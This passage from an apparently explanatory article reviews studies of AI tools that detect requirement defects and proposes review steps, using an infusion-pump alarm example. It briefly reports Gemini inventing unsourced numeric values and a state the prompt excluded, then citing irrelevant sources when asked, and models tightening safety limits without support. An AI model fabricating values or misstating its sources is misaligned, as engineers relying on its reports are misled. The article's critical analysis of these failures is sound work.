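The researchers repeated the test on 20 requirements for a device that fetches books for people in wheelchairs. The requirements came from a classroom exercise in which student engineers with no training in systems engineering had 20 minutes to write as many as they could. These requirements were predictably poor, and all ten models scored higher on them. GPT-5 found 61 percent of the defects, up from 47 percent, and its precision rose from 0.39 to 0.97. The share of defects that Opus 4.7 found rose only from 33 to 35 percent.

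Part of the jump in precision is arithmetic. If p is the share of judgments that are defects, d the share of defects that the model finds, and f its false-alarm rate, then

precision = pd ÷ [pd + (1 − p)f]

The published scores imply that nearly 60 percent of the judgments in the student set were defects, compared with 26 percent in the NASA set. If GPT-5 had kept the same detection and false-alarm rates (d and f) as on the NASA set, its precision would have risen to about 0.73 simply because defects were more common. The rest of the gain was a real improvement, as its false-alarm rate fell from 24 to 3 percent, presumably because crude mistakes are easy to tell apart from acceptable writing.

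The formula also shows that flags become less reliable as defects become rarer, which matters more in practice. If only 5 percent of 1,000 judgments in a mature specification were defects (an invented share), Opus 4.7 at its NASA rates would find about 17 of the 50 defects, miss 33, and raise about 105 false alarms. Only about one flag in seven would be real. Checking becomes more tedious as the specification improves, and reviewers who have just dismissed six wrong flags may well dismiss the real one too. A vendor's demonstration on a badly written sample would not reveal this problem.

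### The 85 percent result

*AI-Assisted Requirements Engineering* (Levy, Winokur and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more favorable conclusion. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 assess requirements from a student project for a system that uses radio tags to track surgical instruments in operating rooms. They then picked 20 requirements on which the models disagreed and sent them to more than 300 systems engineers. Twenty-one engineers completed the survey and two more answered part of it. Most had at least eight years of experience. For each requirement, the engineers said whether it was acceptable or problematic and which properties it violated.

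The paper reports that Claude matched individual engineers' verdicts 85 percent of the time, GPT-4 45 percent and Llama 3 about 48 percent. The researchers conclude that modern models can be about as accurate as experienced systems engineers, so they propose dividing the work between the tool and the engineer.

However, the 85 percent can't be right as described, because the engineers disagreed with each other too much. The paper's own table lists how many of them found a defect in each requirement. For one requirement it was 10 out of 19. If Claude flags that requirement, it agrees with ten engineers and disagrees with nine, and if it passes the requirement, it does worse. The same reasoning applies to all 20. The best possible set of verdicts sides with the majority every time, and that matches 273 of the 394 answers in the table, or 69 percent. No checker that gives one verdict per requirement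 can do better. (The text of the paper gives the number of answers as 380, but the table adds up to 394.)

The most likely explanation is that 85 percent means 17 out of 20, and that the comparison was with the majority verdict on each requirement rather than with individual engineers. GPT-4's 45 percent would then be 9 out of 20, though Llama 3's 47.9 percent doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 20. Even so, 17 out of 20 isn't impressive. The majority found 18 of the requirements defective and one good, and was split on the other, so a tool that flagged every requirement would have scored 18.

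### How much experts disagree

In a table in Levy and colleagues' paper, the share of engineers who found a defect in a requirement ranged from 10 percent for one requirement to 84 percent for two others. For six of the 20 requirements, it was between 40 and 60 percent. Two engineers picked at random would agree on a requirement a little under 60 percent of the time, not much better than the 50 percent expected by chance if each tossed a coin.

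The choice of requirements probably exaggerates this, since cases that split three AI models are likely to be hard for people too. But it still raises a question about the standard used by Shefa and colleagues, which is the consensus of three judges from their own team. They don't report how often the three agreed before they talked. A different panel might have marked a somewhat different set of 30 defects, and some of the answers counted as the models' errors could be defensible.

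Engineers also disagree about what kind of defect a requirement has. Levy and colleagues found that AI and engineers often agreed that a requirement needed work but gave different reasons. The AI cited broken writing rules, while the engineers cited ambiguity and missing context. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026), a model wrote requirements with deliberate flaws, and human evaluators noticed some flaw in 90.9 percent of them but named the intended one in only 60.6 percent.

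The two main studies are hard to compare because Levy and colleagues ask for one verdict per requirement, while Shefa and colleagues ask for a verdict on every property. If a model labels a requirement ambiguous and the experts call the same problem incomplete, the strict scoring counts one miss and one false alarm, even though a reviewer who followed up the flag would probably have found the problem. Opus 4.7 may therefore be somewhat more useful than 10 defects out of 30 suggests.

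The studies also test different properties. Levy and colleagues left out "correct" and "conforming" because they thought AI could not assess them reliably. In the NASA set, those two properties account for 19 of the 30 defects.

### Later models, and checkers with expert rules

Shefa and colleagues tested plain models with a plain prompt and suggested that engineering knowledge would help more than waiting for better models. To test this, they built a tool, described in *MARQ* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026), whose prompt includes a checklist of rules for each INCOSE property as well as the one-sentence definition. A team member wrote the rules by recording how the experts had reasoned when they judged requirements, and supplemented them from INCOSE's guidance and textbooks.

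The team used the same 13 requirements and again ran every version 100 times. Dropping the "unsure" label left 104 judgments, of which 30 were defects and 74 were sound. The counts below are approximations calculated from the median rates.

| Checker | Defects found, of 30 | False alarms, of 74 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 19 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 with rules | 25 | 8 | 0.76 |
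| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 | 25 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with rules | 27 | 30 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5 | 24 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 12B with rules | 17 | 15 | 0.53 |

Even without the rules, Opus 5 found nearly twice as many defects as Opus 4.7 had. The increase overstates the improvement, because about five of the nine extra defects concern conformance, and Opus 5 found those by flagging at least 12 of the 13 requirements as nonconforming in a typical run. It still found only one of the nine correctness defects and missed the necessity defect in nearly every run.

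With the rules, Opus 5 typically found all nine correctness defects but also wrongly flagged one of the four correct requirements. It found the necessity defect every time. Its worst run with the rules was better than its best run without them. It got worse at a few things, however. For example, it missed one of the two singularity defects in every run with the rules, though it typically found both without them.

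With the same rules, GPT-5.6 Sol found even more defects than Opus 5, but it also raised so many more false alarms that its high detection rate is of little use. It typically judged nine of the 13 requirements unnecessary when only one was, and it called nearly every complete requirement incomplete, with or without the rules.

Gemma 3 12B is a small open model that a company can run on its own computers, which matters for defense or export-controlled work. With the rules, its typical run was about as good overall as a plain run of the two large models. But its runs found anywhere from 20 to 100 percent of the defects, so a single run was unreliable.

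The main reason for caution is that the same panel supplied both the answer key for the 13 requirements and the reasoning behind the rules. The rules never mention the NASA device, and the researchers argue that such a tool is meant to reproduce a panel's judgments. That's fair if a company wants a checker that applies its own house rules. But the team hasn't yet tested the rules on requirements the panel had never seen, and the gain on a new project could easily be smaller.

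Some evidence supports giving AI checkers explicit criteria. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* reports that naming the rule to check raised detection from about 30 percent to 83 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 93 percent for GLM-5, far more than voting did, though the comparison doesn't include false alarms. In *DeepQuali* (Trendowicz, Seifert and colleagues, 2026), experts at two small companies largely agreed with GPT-4o's ratings of short software requirements when it worked from an explicit definition of quality.

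Giving a model project documents can also help. Shefa and colleagues cite two studies that tested this. Poulsen and colleagues found that a model detected ambiguity better and raised fewer false alarms when given information from the documentation of the James Webb Space Telescope. Aysan and colleagues found that domain documents helped with ambiguity but had mixed effects for conflicts between requirements.

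### Checkers that look for one kind of defect

Another approach is to give the tool a narrower job. *Context-Adaptive Requirements Defect Prediction through Human-LLM Collaboration* (Unterbusch and Vogelsang, 2026) uses 1,266 Mercedes-Benz requirements that contain vague words. The company's test engineers had decided whether each vague word was a problem. They marked "certain crash levels" as a defect because nobody had defined the levels, but accepted "the appropriate audio output of the selected occupants" because the rest of the sentence made the meaning clear.

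GPT-4.1 mini had the opposite weakness to Opus 4.7. It caught over 98 percent of the defects, but its precision was only about 0.55 to 0.57. Half of the requirements in this set were defective, so flagging every requirement would have given a precision of 0.50, which means the model barely distinguished defective requirements from sound ones.

The researchers then included 12 similar requirements in each prompt, with the correct verdict and a one-sentence reason for each. A pool of just 20 such examples raised precision to 0.68, while the model still caught 97 percent of the defects. Judging from these scores, the false-alarm rate fell from about 74 to 46 percent. Without the reasons, the examples helped less and the model missed more defects. In *Requirements Ambiguity Detection and Explanation with LLMs*, Bashir, Ferrari and colleagues (2025) also found that ten relevant examples improved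 results by 20.2 percent on average across three industrial datasets.

Projects that already keep records of their reviews could supply such examples with little extra work. In the Mercedes-Benz experiment, though, a model wrote the explanations after seeing the right answers, and the researchers corrected them. Busy engineers may not write explanations as good.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses the variation between runs to test for ambiguity. Its tool, VERIMED, has a language model translate the same requirement into formal logic several times. A solver, a program that works out whether logical formulas can be true together, then compares the translations. If they differ in meaning, the wording probably allows more than one reading. For the pump's "within 60 seconds", one translation might count from when the tube becomes blocked and another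 from when the pressure reaches a threshold, and the solver would detect the difference.

This method uses randomness cleverly, but it has the same weakness as repeated checking. The VERIMED paper notes that models tend to resolve an ambiguity by choosing the most common reading. If every translation uses that reading, the solver finds no disagreement and the ambiguity goes undetected.

### Contradictions and gaps

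Both main studies assess requirements one at a time, so they can't show whether a checker would notice that the pump's two requirements contradict each other, or that nothing limits the surge of drug when the tube clears. Researchers have tested AI tools less on the properties that INCOSE defines for whole sets of requirements. In an earlier study by Mahbub and colleagues, which Shefa and colleagues cite, 41 to 61 percent of GPT-4's reports of ambiguities, conflicts and inconsistencies were correct, depending on the case.

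A more recent paper, *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026), tested a language model on a different kind of document, the written rules that govern how an AI model should behave. When the researchers first simply asked the model to find contradictions, it reported 16, none of them valid. They then built a system that extracts the individual rules, links those that might apply together, and has the model look for a concrete situation in which two rules both apply and can't both be met. For the pump, that would be a blockage that has raised the pressure for 70 seconds, when the alarm is already overdue but the pump still has to ignore the rise. The system reported 13 contradictions, of which five were valid. When the researchers kept the links but dropped the search for a concrete situation, the model reported 221 contradictions, of which only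 three were valid.

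## Which checks should an AI-assisted requirement pass before approval?

No single check finds every kind of error in an AI draft. A simple program can spot a vague word. But it takes a calculation to show that a pump can't react within five seconds, and a conversation with a nurse to find out whether it needs to. A team therefore needs several checks, roughly in this order:

| Check | What it catches | What it can't catch | Who or what does it |
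|---|---|---|---|
| Source check | Unsupported values and duties, lost conditions | A source that is wrong | An engineer with the documents open |
| Wording rules | Vague words, combined functions | A precise but wrong value | Rule-based software or an AI tool |
| Sentence pattern | A missing trigger, state or system name | The wrong trigger | The author or an AI tool |
| Consistency check | Requirements that can't all hold at once | A fault that contradicts nothing | A logic solver or AI tool, then an engineer |
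| Feasibility analysis | Values that physics or the budget rules out | An achievable value that helps nobody | A specialist |
| Validation | A requirement that doesn't meet the need or control the hazard | Needs that nobody mentions | Users and a safety engineer |
| Search for missing requirements | Gaps | It can never prove that no gap remains | A safety engineer, with suggestions from AI tools |
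| Approval | Skipped checks and open questions | Errors that everyone has missed | The approving engineer |

Suppose an AI tool drafts this requirement for the infusion pump (all the pump's values here are invented):

> The pump shall promptly alert the user within 5 seconds of an occlusion and stop the infusion.

An occlusion is a blockage in the tube. The specification still contains the earlier requirement that the pump ignore pressure rises lasting less than 90 seconds.

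### Source check

The reviewer checks each part of the sentence against the material the tool received. The need supports an alert. "The user" is too vague, because the need is about the nurse, who is in the corridor behind a closed door according to the notes. Nothing in the material supports "5 seconds" or "stop the infusion", and the hazard is that the drug stops. Stopping the pump may still be right, but someone has to justify it.

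This check should come first, because the 5 seconds will look more deliberate once a tool has tidied the sentence and deleted "promptly".

A short script could do part of the work by listing every number in the draft that doesn't appear in the sources, which would flag the 5. It couldn't determine whether a matching number refers to the same thing, so an engineer still has to read the passage.

Detailed technical values need the closest scrutiny. *ARGOS* (2026), a tool that writes safety requirements for robots, specifies only what the robot must do and leaves out low-level technical parameters, because language models often produce "physical hallucinations" when generating such values.

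The reviewer should also check that the tool read the right material. In the February 2026 edition of PPI SyEN, John Fitch describes another trial with his crash barrier, using the free version of Google's Gemini. He asked it to classify the requirements in "Table 4-7" of an article when he meant Tables 4 to 7. Gemini returned five requirements instead of more than 60, and none matched the wording in the article. Fitch noticed the typo only during his final review. He now recommends asking the tool to state its assumptions and count the items before it starts.

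### Wording rules

A rule-based program compares the text with a list of forbidden words and constructions and gives the same answer every time. Here it would flag "promptly" as vague and "alert … and stop" as two functions in one requirement.

The original sentence doesn't make clear whether the 5 seconds apply to the stop as well as the alert, and splitting it means choosing one reading. An AI tool that splits requirements automatically will make that choice, perhaps without reporting it, so an engineer should see the split before it replaces the original.

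The draft leaves open when the 5 seconds start, and checking it against a list of forbidden words won't reveal this. If they start when the pump detects the blockage, the pump could take half an hour to detect it and still comply.

VERIMED, the ambiguity checker from *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, can catch problems like this. In a test on 64 requirements for a dialysis machine, it translated each requirement into logic several times, and the translations disagreed for 12. One problem was a pair of flow ranges, 0 to 200 and 200 to 400 mL per minute, that both seemed to include exactly 200. A language model then reworded all 12 until their translations agreed. Agreement shows only that the new wording is clear. The wording may still have a meaning that nobody intended, so someone who knows the intent has to confirm it.

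### Sentence patterns

Engineers at Rolls-Royce devised the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS) while they were extracting requirements for engine controllers from airworthiness rules. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)* (2009), set out five patterns:

| Pattern | Form | Pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous (always active) | The [system] shall [response] | The pump shall record every alarm. |
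| Event-driven | When [trigger], the [system] shall [response] | When the nurse presses "stop", the pump shall stop pumping. |
| State-driven | While [state], the [system] shall [response] | While running on its battery, the pump shall display the remaining charge. |
| Optional feature | Where the system has [feature], the [system] shall [response] | Where the pump has a wireless link, the pump shall send each alarm to the nurses' station. |
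| Unwanted behavior | If [trigger], then the [system] shall [response] | If the tube becomes blocked, then the pump shall sound an alarm. |

Authors can combine the keywords, for example to require different responses to the same event in flight and on the ground. EARS is still widely enough used that *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026), a literature review, presents it as one of two classic templates. The other, Rupp's template, is only for functional requirements.

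The Rolls-Royce team counted eight kinds of wording problem before and after rewriting one section of the rules, and five disappeared. The case study was small, and the team was still adjusting the patterns as it worked. The study also didn't look at conflicts between requirements or missing trace links, partly because the section contained none.

A sentence can follow a pattern perfectly and still be a poor requirement. One of the team's own rewrites forbids "unacceptable thrust or power oscillations" without defining "unacceptable". In the pump draft, "If the tube becomes blocked, then the pump shall alert the nurse within 5 seconds" is proper EARS, but the 5 seconds still has no source.

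Language models can follow a grammar while changing a rule's content. In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026), several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, revised safety rules within a fixed grammar. They kept to the grammar but tended to tighten limits, and occasionally added constraints, when nothing in the description of the system's operating conditions supported the change. The paper recommends flagging every new or tightened limit, however convincing the model's explanation. A tighter limit isn't automatically safer, because nurses will learn to ignore a pump that raises the alarm at every slight rise in pressure.

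### What happened when a template had more fields

Fitch's February trial compared EARS with a template from his employer, Project Performance International (PPI), which teaches it in its courses. The PPI template splits a requirement into nine elements, including the actor, the conditions, the action, its object, up to three constraints, and any exceptions. Over three hours, Gemini rewrote 12 rough requirements in both forms, with instructions to ignore one version when writing the other. Three of the results were:

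| Rough requirement | EARS version | PPI version |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier units fracture on impact | "Immediately" | Within 50 milliseconds, exposing at least 90% of the surface of the material inside |
| Keep moisture out | No liquid water or vapor gets in | Meets the IP67 standard for sealing, throughout the service life |
| Limit flying debris | Fragments over 0.5 pounds stay within 20 feet | No fragment above 40 joules leaves the safety zone, unless the car is going faster than 75 mph |

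Fitch concludes that EARS is good for simplicity and the PPI template for completeness and precision. He suggests discussing early EARS versions with stakeholders and then writing the final specification with the PPI template. That's plausible, and the PPI versions are easier to test. But his article gives no source for the 50 milliseconds, the IP67 rating or the 40 joules. Gemini seems to have filled the extra fields with plausible values.

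The two debris requirements aren't equivalent. A one-pound fragment that rolls past the 20-foot line at walking pace violates the EARS version, but it has less than one joule of energy, so it satisfies the PPI version. When Fitch asked why the units differed, Gemini's answer was that EARS favors readability and the PPI template favors analysis. When Fitch asked for sources, the response cited descriptions of the two methods, which have nothing to do with how much debris is dangerous.

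The trial was a single session with a free tool, so it can't show which template works better with AI. It does suggest that a detailed template needs a strict source check, and that the prompt should tell the model to write "to be determined" in any field the sources don't fill. That instruction may not be enough, because Gemini invented a "Transport State" even though Fitch's prompt limited it to the barrier's documented states.

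### Consistency check

This draft, like the earlier one, contradicts the 90-second rule. A person may notice the contradiction when the two requirements are on the same page. In a specification with thousands of requirements, the team needs software to find requirements that may conflict.

VERIMED's solver can also test a whole set of requirements for consistency. The tool's developers, Bethel Hall and William Eiers, wrote a faulty version of each of the 64 dialysis requirements and inserted the faulty versions one at a time. All 64 altered sets remained consistent. For example, the original set required the machine to disconnect the patient and sound an alarm if the dialysis fluid fell below 33°C. The faulty version required the opposite, but it didn't contradict anything else in the set.

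The tool still caught 63 of the 64 faults, each time by comparing the faulty requirement with the original. That makes it promising for checking AI rewrites of requirements that engineers have already approved, because the solver can show whether the rewrite changed the meaning. This comparison isn't possible for a new draft, which has no approved original.

The solver also flagged two requirements as redundant, but nobody should delete such requirements automatically. One of them called for an alarm if the pressure in the patient's return line fell below a limit. Another requirement specified that the pressure always stays well above that limit, so logically the alarm could never sound. But the alarm is there in case the pressure falls anyway. Hall and Eiers treat redundancy as a prompt for an engineer to review the requirement.

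VERIMED also only approximates requirements about time, which could be a problem for the pump. A solver checks only what somebody has formalized. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026), which concerns data for European train control, proposes that a language model suggest rules or corrections, a formal tool test them, and an engineer confirm the result. The paper warns that errors can go undetected if the rule that should catch them is missing or wrong.

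### Feasibility analysis

The pump detects a blockage from the pressure in the tube. As the pump keeps pushing, the tube stretches a little and stores the drug that can't get out. Suppose it stores 0.5 mL for every 100 kilopascals (kPa) of extra pressure, and the alarm sounds at 80 kPa. The time to reach the alarm is

time = volume stored at the threshold ÷ flow rate

At 80 kPa, the tube has stored 0.4 mL. At a flow of 1 mL per hour, the pump needs 24 minutes to deliver that much, but the draft allows 5 seconds.

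If the team lowered the threshold enough for the alarm to sound after 5 seconds, the pump would sound false alarms all day. At 20 kPa, the tube stores 0.1 mL and the alarm sounds after 6 minutes. A 5-second alarm would need a threshold of about 0.3 kPa, which is roughly the pressure change when the patient raises an arm by three centimeters.

A test might not reveal this. At 300 mL per hour, the pressure reaches 80 kPa in 4.8 seconds, so a tester who chose that flow rate would record a pass. The requirement therefore has to state the flow rates at which it applies. In this example, the pump runs at 1 to 300 mL per hour.

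A language model might well do this calculation correctly if asked to and given the tube's properties. But the specialist still has to confirm that those properties are right for the tubes the hospital buys.

### Validation against the need and the hazard

The feasibility analysis shows that 6 minutes is possible, but the team has to ask the people who know the drug and the ward whether that is soon enough. Suppose the hospital's pharmacist says the most critical drug may stop for at most 15 minutes, and the nurses say they need up to 5 minutes to reach the bed and clear the tube. The pump then has to sound the alarm within 10 minutes, which it does with a threshold of 20 kPa but not with one of 80 kPa.

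The right value, 10 minutes, is 120 times longer than the 5 seconds in the AI draft. Without the pharmacist's answer, 10 minutes would have looked careless by comparison.

The same conversation should cover how loud the alarm must be for nurses to hear it through the closed door. The safety engineer should also ask which drugs and patients the staff had in mind, because their answers may not apply to, for example, a premature baby.

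### Search for missing requirements

This draft also doesn't limit the surge of drug when the tube clears. With the 80 kPa threshold, the tube holds 0.4 mL of the drug when the nurse straightens the kink, even if the pump has stopped. At 1 mL per hour, that is 24 minutes' worth, and it can enter the patient's vein almost at once.

A team can find such gaps by asking, for each event in the specification, what happens when it ends, happens twice or happens at the worst time. Mavin and colleagues gave unwanted behavior its own pattern, "If … then", because in their experience it is a major source of omissions. A team can therefore also check whether each listed hazard has a requirement in that form.

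AI tools are useful here because a bad suggestion does little harm beyond the time it takes to reject. The *ARGOS* developers used their tool to expand 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazard scenarios. For *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges* (2026), researchers asked several models for the security requirements of a simulated network where people practice cyberdefense. Nine of the 27 final requirements each came from a single model. For instance, only GPT-5.2 suggested the requirement for alerting. None of the nine came from Grok.

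Suppose the pharmacist now says that a sudden extra dose of up to 0.15 mL is safe. At the 20 kPa threshold, the stored volume is 0.1 mL, which leaves some margin. But the new limit conflicts with the old requirement to ignore pressure rises of less than 90 seconds, because at any flow above 6 mL per hour the pump delivers more than 0.15 mL in that time. The 90-second figure never had a source, so the team deletes that requirement. The team has to repeat the consistency check each time it adds or changes a requirement.

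### Dividing the work between the tool and the engineer

Levy and colleagues propose a division of work for seven properties of a good requirement. The table uses INCOSE's names for them.

| Property | What the AI tool does | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Flags vague terms | Resolves ambiguities that depend on the field or context |
| Singular | Splits combined requirements | Reviews and approves the split |
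| Appropriate | Detects design choices | Judges them against the architecture |
| Complete | Points out missing values, units and standard limits | Checks against stakeholders' needs |
| Verifiable | Looks for measurable targets | Confirms that the project can run the test |
| Necessary | Flags possible duplicates and out-of-scope items | Decides |
| Feasible | Flags extreme values | Decides |

The tool goes through the draft first, then the engineer reviews what it flagged and finally concentrates on whether each requirement is necessary and feasible. It is sensible to have software handle the tedious wording problems so that people have more time for judgment, but Levy and colleagues haven't tested whether this works.

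In the pump draft, the tool would remove "promptly" and split the sentence. It would then accept "5 seconds" because the value is measurable and not extreme for an alarm. The scheme leaves out the "correct" property, so it doesn't assign anyone to compare the requirement with its source. A team that adopts the scheme should have an engineer make that comparison. The engineer should also read the requirements that the tool didn't flag, since AI checkers miss many defects.

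### More severe hazards need deeper checks

A project can't give every requirement the attention that the pump alarm received. It makes sense to set the depth by the worst harm that could follow if the requirement were wrong. Here is one possible scheme:

| Worst harm | Source and wording | Feasibility and validation | Search for gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience | Software checks everything, and an engineer samples the results | The author's judgment | An AI tool's suggestions |
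| Minor or reversible injury | An engineer traces every value | A specialist reviews the reasoning, and a user confirms the need | The author and a colleague go through the hazard list |
| Serious injury or death | Two engineers trace every value independently | A written calculation or experiment, plus validation with users and a safety engineer | A team session on hazards, with suggestions from several models |

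The safety engineer should assign the level before anyone sees the results of the AI checks. A requirement's topic can be misleading. The 90-second rule looks like a comfort feature because its stated purpose is to avoid nuisance alarms. If somebody had put it in the top row for that reason, it would have received almost no scrutiny, even though it could delay a critical alarm and allow a dangerous dose.

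### Do the checks cost more than the drafting saves?

For some requirements, this process probably takes longer than writing them by hand. Fitch's first trial took about three minutes per requirement. The February trial took about 15 minutes per requirement, with an average of one extra round of correction each, and he expects three or more rounds where defects are costly. Neither trial included a feasibility calculation or a conversation with users.

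But most of the checks aren't a cost of using AI. If an engineer had written "within 5 seconds" by hand, the team would still have needed the calculation and the pharmacist. The fair comparison counts only the additional work:

net saving = (time to write by hand − time to draft with AI) − extra checking that the AI draft needs

The main extra check for an AI-drafted requirement is usually tracing its values to their sources, because a human author generally knows where a number came from. If a requirement takes 20 minutes to write by hand and 3 with AI, and an engineer needs 5 minutes to trace each value, the AI draft saves time only if it has three or fewer values to trace. Prompting the tool to leave unknown values blank therefore saves work as well as reducing risk.

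There is little direct evidence on the net time saving. *AI-driven Software Development* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) reports mixed results for software development. Some experiments found large time savings, but experienced programmers working on familiar code took longer with AI, partly because they had to review and correct its suggestions. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes a small trial of checking rather than drafting, in which participants had to resolve conflicts among four rules. Working by hand, they had resolved two in each of two case studies when time ran out. With AI help, they resolved all four in 12.5 minutes in one case study and 25 minutes in the other. *Towards Human-AI Synergy in Requirements Engineering* (Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues, 2025) describes a more useful comparison, which was planned to measure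 both time and errors in AI-assisted and manual work on 20 short software requirements.

If a team finds that checking its most critical requirements against their sources takes as much time as AI drafting saves, it can write those requirements by hand and still use AI to look for gaps.

### Approval

A named person should deliberately approve each requirement, and software can at least make sure that this happens. *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype built around this step. The prototype drafts acceptance criteria, the conditions a team uses to decide whether software does what a user asked for.

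The user enters a request, and up to four models draft criteria side by side. If the user turns on retrieval, the prototype first searches a collection of examples for similar text, adds the best matches to the prompt, and lets the user inspect them. The user then accepts, edits or regenerates the criteria. The criteria become final only when the user submits them, a step the researchers call ratification. The prototype logs the decision.

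Showing several drafts helps because differences between them can reveal that the request was unclear. The retrieved text needs more caution because it comes from examples in other fields, not from the project's own documents. If a similar tool retrieved "5 seconds" from another pump's specification, a hurried reviewer could mistake that specification for the requirement's source. For safety work, a tool like this should search the project's approved documents and label anything else as an example.

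Abbasi and colleagues say that ratification records a decision but doesn't prove that the criteria are correct. In their illustration, the final version includes two similar criteria from different models. They haven't yet evaluated whether the process reduces errors.

An approving engineer therefore needs more than a button. Each requirement should arrive with the source or calculation behind every value and a list of open questions, and the engineer should refuse any safety requirement that still has one. For the pump, this is what the engineer would receive:

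| Corrected requirement | Basis for its values |
|---|---|
| While the pump is infusing at 1 to 300 mL per hour, if the tube becomes blocked, then the pump shall sound the blockage alarm within 10 minutes of the start of the blockage. | The pharmacist's limit of 15 minutes without the drug, minus 5 minutes for the nurse to respond |
| While the blockage alarm is active, the pump shall produce a sound level of at least 80 decibels at a distance of 1 meter. | The hospital notes, plus measurements in the corridor with the patient's door closed |
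| When the blockage alarm starts, the pump shall stop pumping within 0.5 seconds. | At 300 mL per hour, the pump adds 0.04 mL in that time, which brings the stored dose to 0.14 mL |
| If a blockage clears, then the pump shall release no more than 0.15 mL of stored drug into the patient. | The pharmacist's limit on a sudden extra dose |

The 20 kPa threshold is a design choice, so it isn't in the table. It belongs in the requirements for the pressure sensor, with trace links to the 10-minute and 0.15 mL limits. If nurses later complain about nuisance alarms and somebody wants to raise the threshold, those links will show which limits to recheck.

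## Does human review catch the errors that AI tools make?

Every check on the pump's alarm requirement depends on a person noticing problems, such as a 5-second limit with no source, and people are not very reliable at this. In one experiment, professional developers found about half of the problems planted in short programs, and they did no better when they started from an AI tool's review. The recent studies of people working with AI tools mostly concern code, with a little evidence from medical notes and from requirements for two video games. None tests safety requirements.

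### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong suggestion, such as the 5 seconds, or to overlook a problem because the tool didn't report it. If an AI checker flags only the word "promptly" in the pump draft, the reviewer may delete that word and move on, leaving in place the rule to ignore short pressure rises.

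In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over the routine work, people have to supervise it and step in when it fails, but they no longer get the practice that stepping in requires. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) summarizes later research, which found that people monitored reliable machines less closely and tended to defer to a recommendation instead of looking for the relevant information themselves.

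Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. Suppose an engineer needs 5 minutes to trace a value to its source. If one value in five is wrong, the engineer finds an error about every 25 minutes, and the work feels worthwhile. If one in 100 is wrong, even a perfect reviewer finds only one error in more than eight hours. A reviewer who misses half the errors finds one about every two working days, and will think the tool's error rate is half what it is. One of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described how attention lapses: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

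A better tool may therefore improve a specification less than its error rate suggests. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tool's errors fall from 10 to 2 per 100 requirements, but the share that reviewers miss rises from 30 to 80 percent because they check less carefully. The number of errors that remain after review then falls only from 3 to 1.6 per 100.

### What reviewers missed in experiments

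In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) had 34 computer engineering students inspect about 40 requirements for the game Arkanoid and, a week later, about 40 for Snake. Roughly half of the requirements had a problem, such as a vague pronoun or a number that contradicted another. Each student used ChatGPT in only one of the two sessions.

When the students used ChatGPT, they scored about 8 percent lower on detecting problems and took just as long. They were equally good at judging whether a problem they had found was harmful. Broccia and colleagues suspect that some students left part of the inspection to ChatGPT. The result is uncertain because the ranges of plausible scores with and without ChatGPT overlap. People had written these requirements, so the experiment doesn't show how well anyone catches errors in an AI draft.

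In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 professional developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, carry out 72 reviews of short programs with planted problems. The developers had no help for a third of the reviews and started from a ChatGPT review for another third. For the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers passed off as automatically generated.

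Developers without help found a median of 50 percent of the planted problems. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42 percent of them on average. Developers who started from those reviews also reached a median of 50 percent, so they added very little. They mostly commented on the places ChatGPT had pointed to. They wrote longer reviews and reported more minor problems than developers without help, but they saved no time and were no more confident. One of the serious errors ChatGPT missed was a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

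Developers who received the complete list usually reported every planted problem, so people can follow a good list well. They have trouble when the list is incomplete and nothing in it shows what is missing.

Dissanayake and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they were highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't reveal the defect, and others misinterpreted evidence of it. This is a concern for requirements review because nearly all requirements errors are silent at the time of approval. For example, a wrong alarm limit for a pump causes no visible failure until someone builds the pump.

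Reviewers find it especially hard to notice what a document leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, cites an experiment in which physicians who reviewed notes without the source document caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. The paper's best AI checkers did about as well, at 25 to 37 percent. Without the hospital notes, a reviewer of the first pump draft couldn't have known that nurses have to hear the alarm through a closed door.

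*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) examined whether labeling code as AI-written makes people review it more carefully. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners while they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labeled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at the labeled passages for longer, by up to 60 percent for complex code, but their eye movements were no more thorough. The researchers didn't measure how many faults participants found. The label also showed the prompt supposedly given to the tool, which 14 participants used to guide their review. Showing reviewers the prompt may be more useful than labeling the code as AI-written.

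### What happened to review when output doubled

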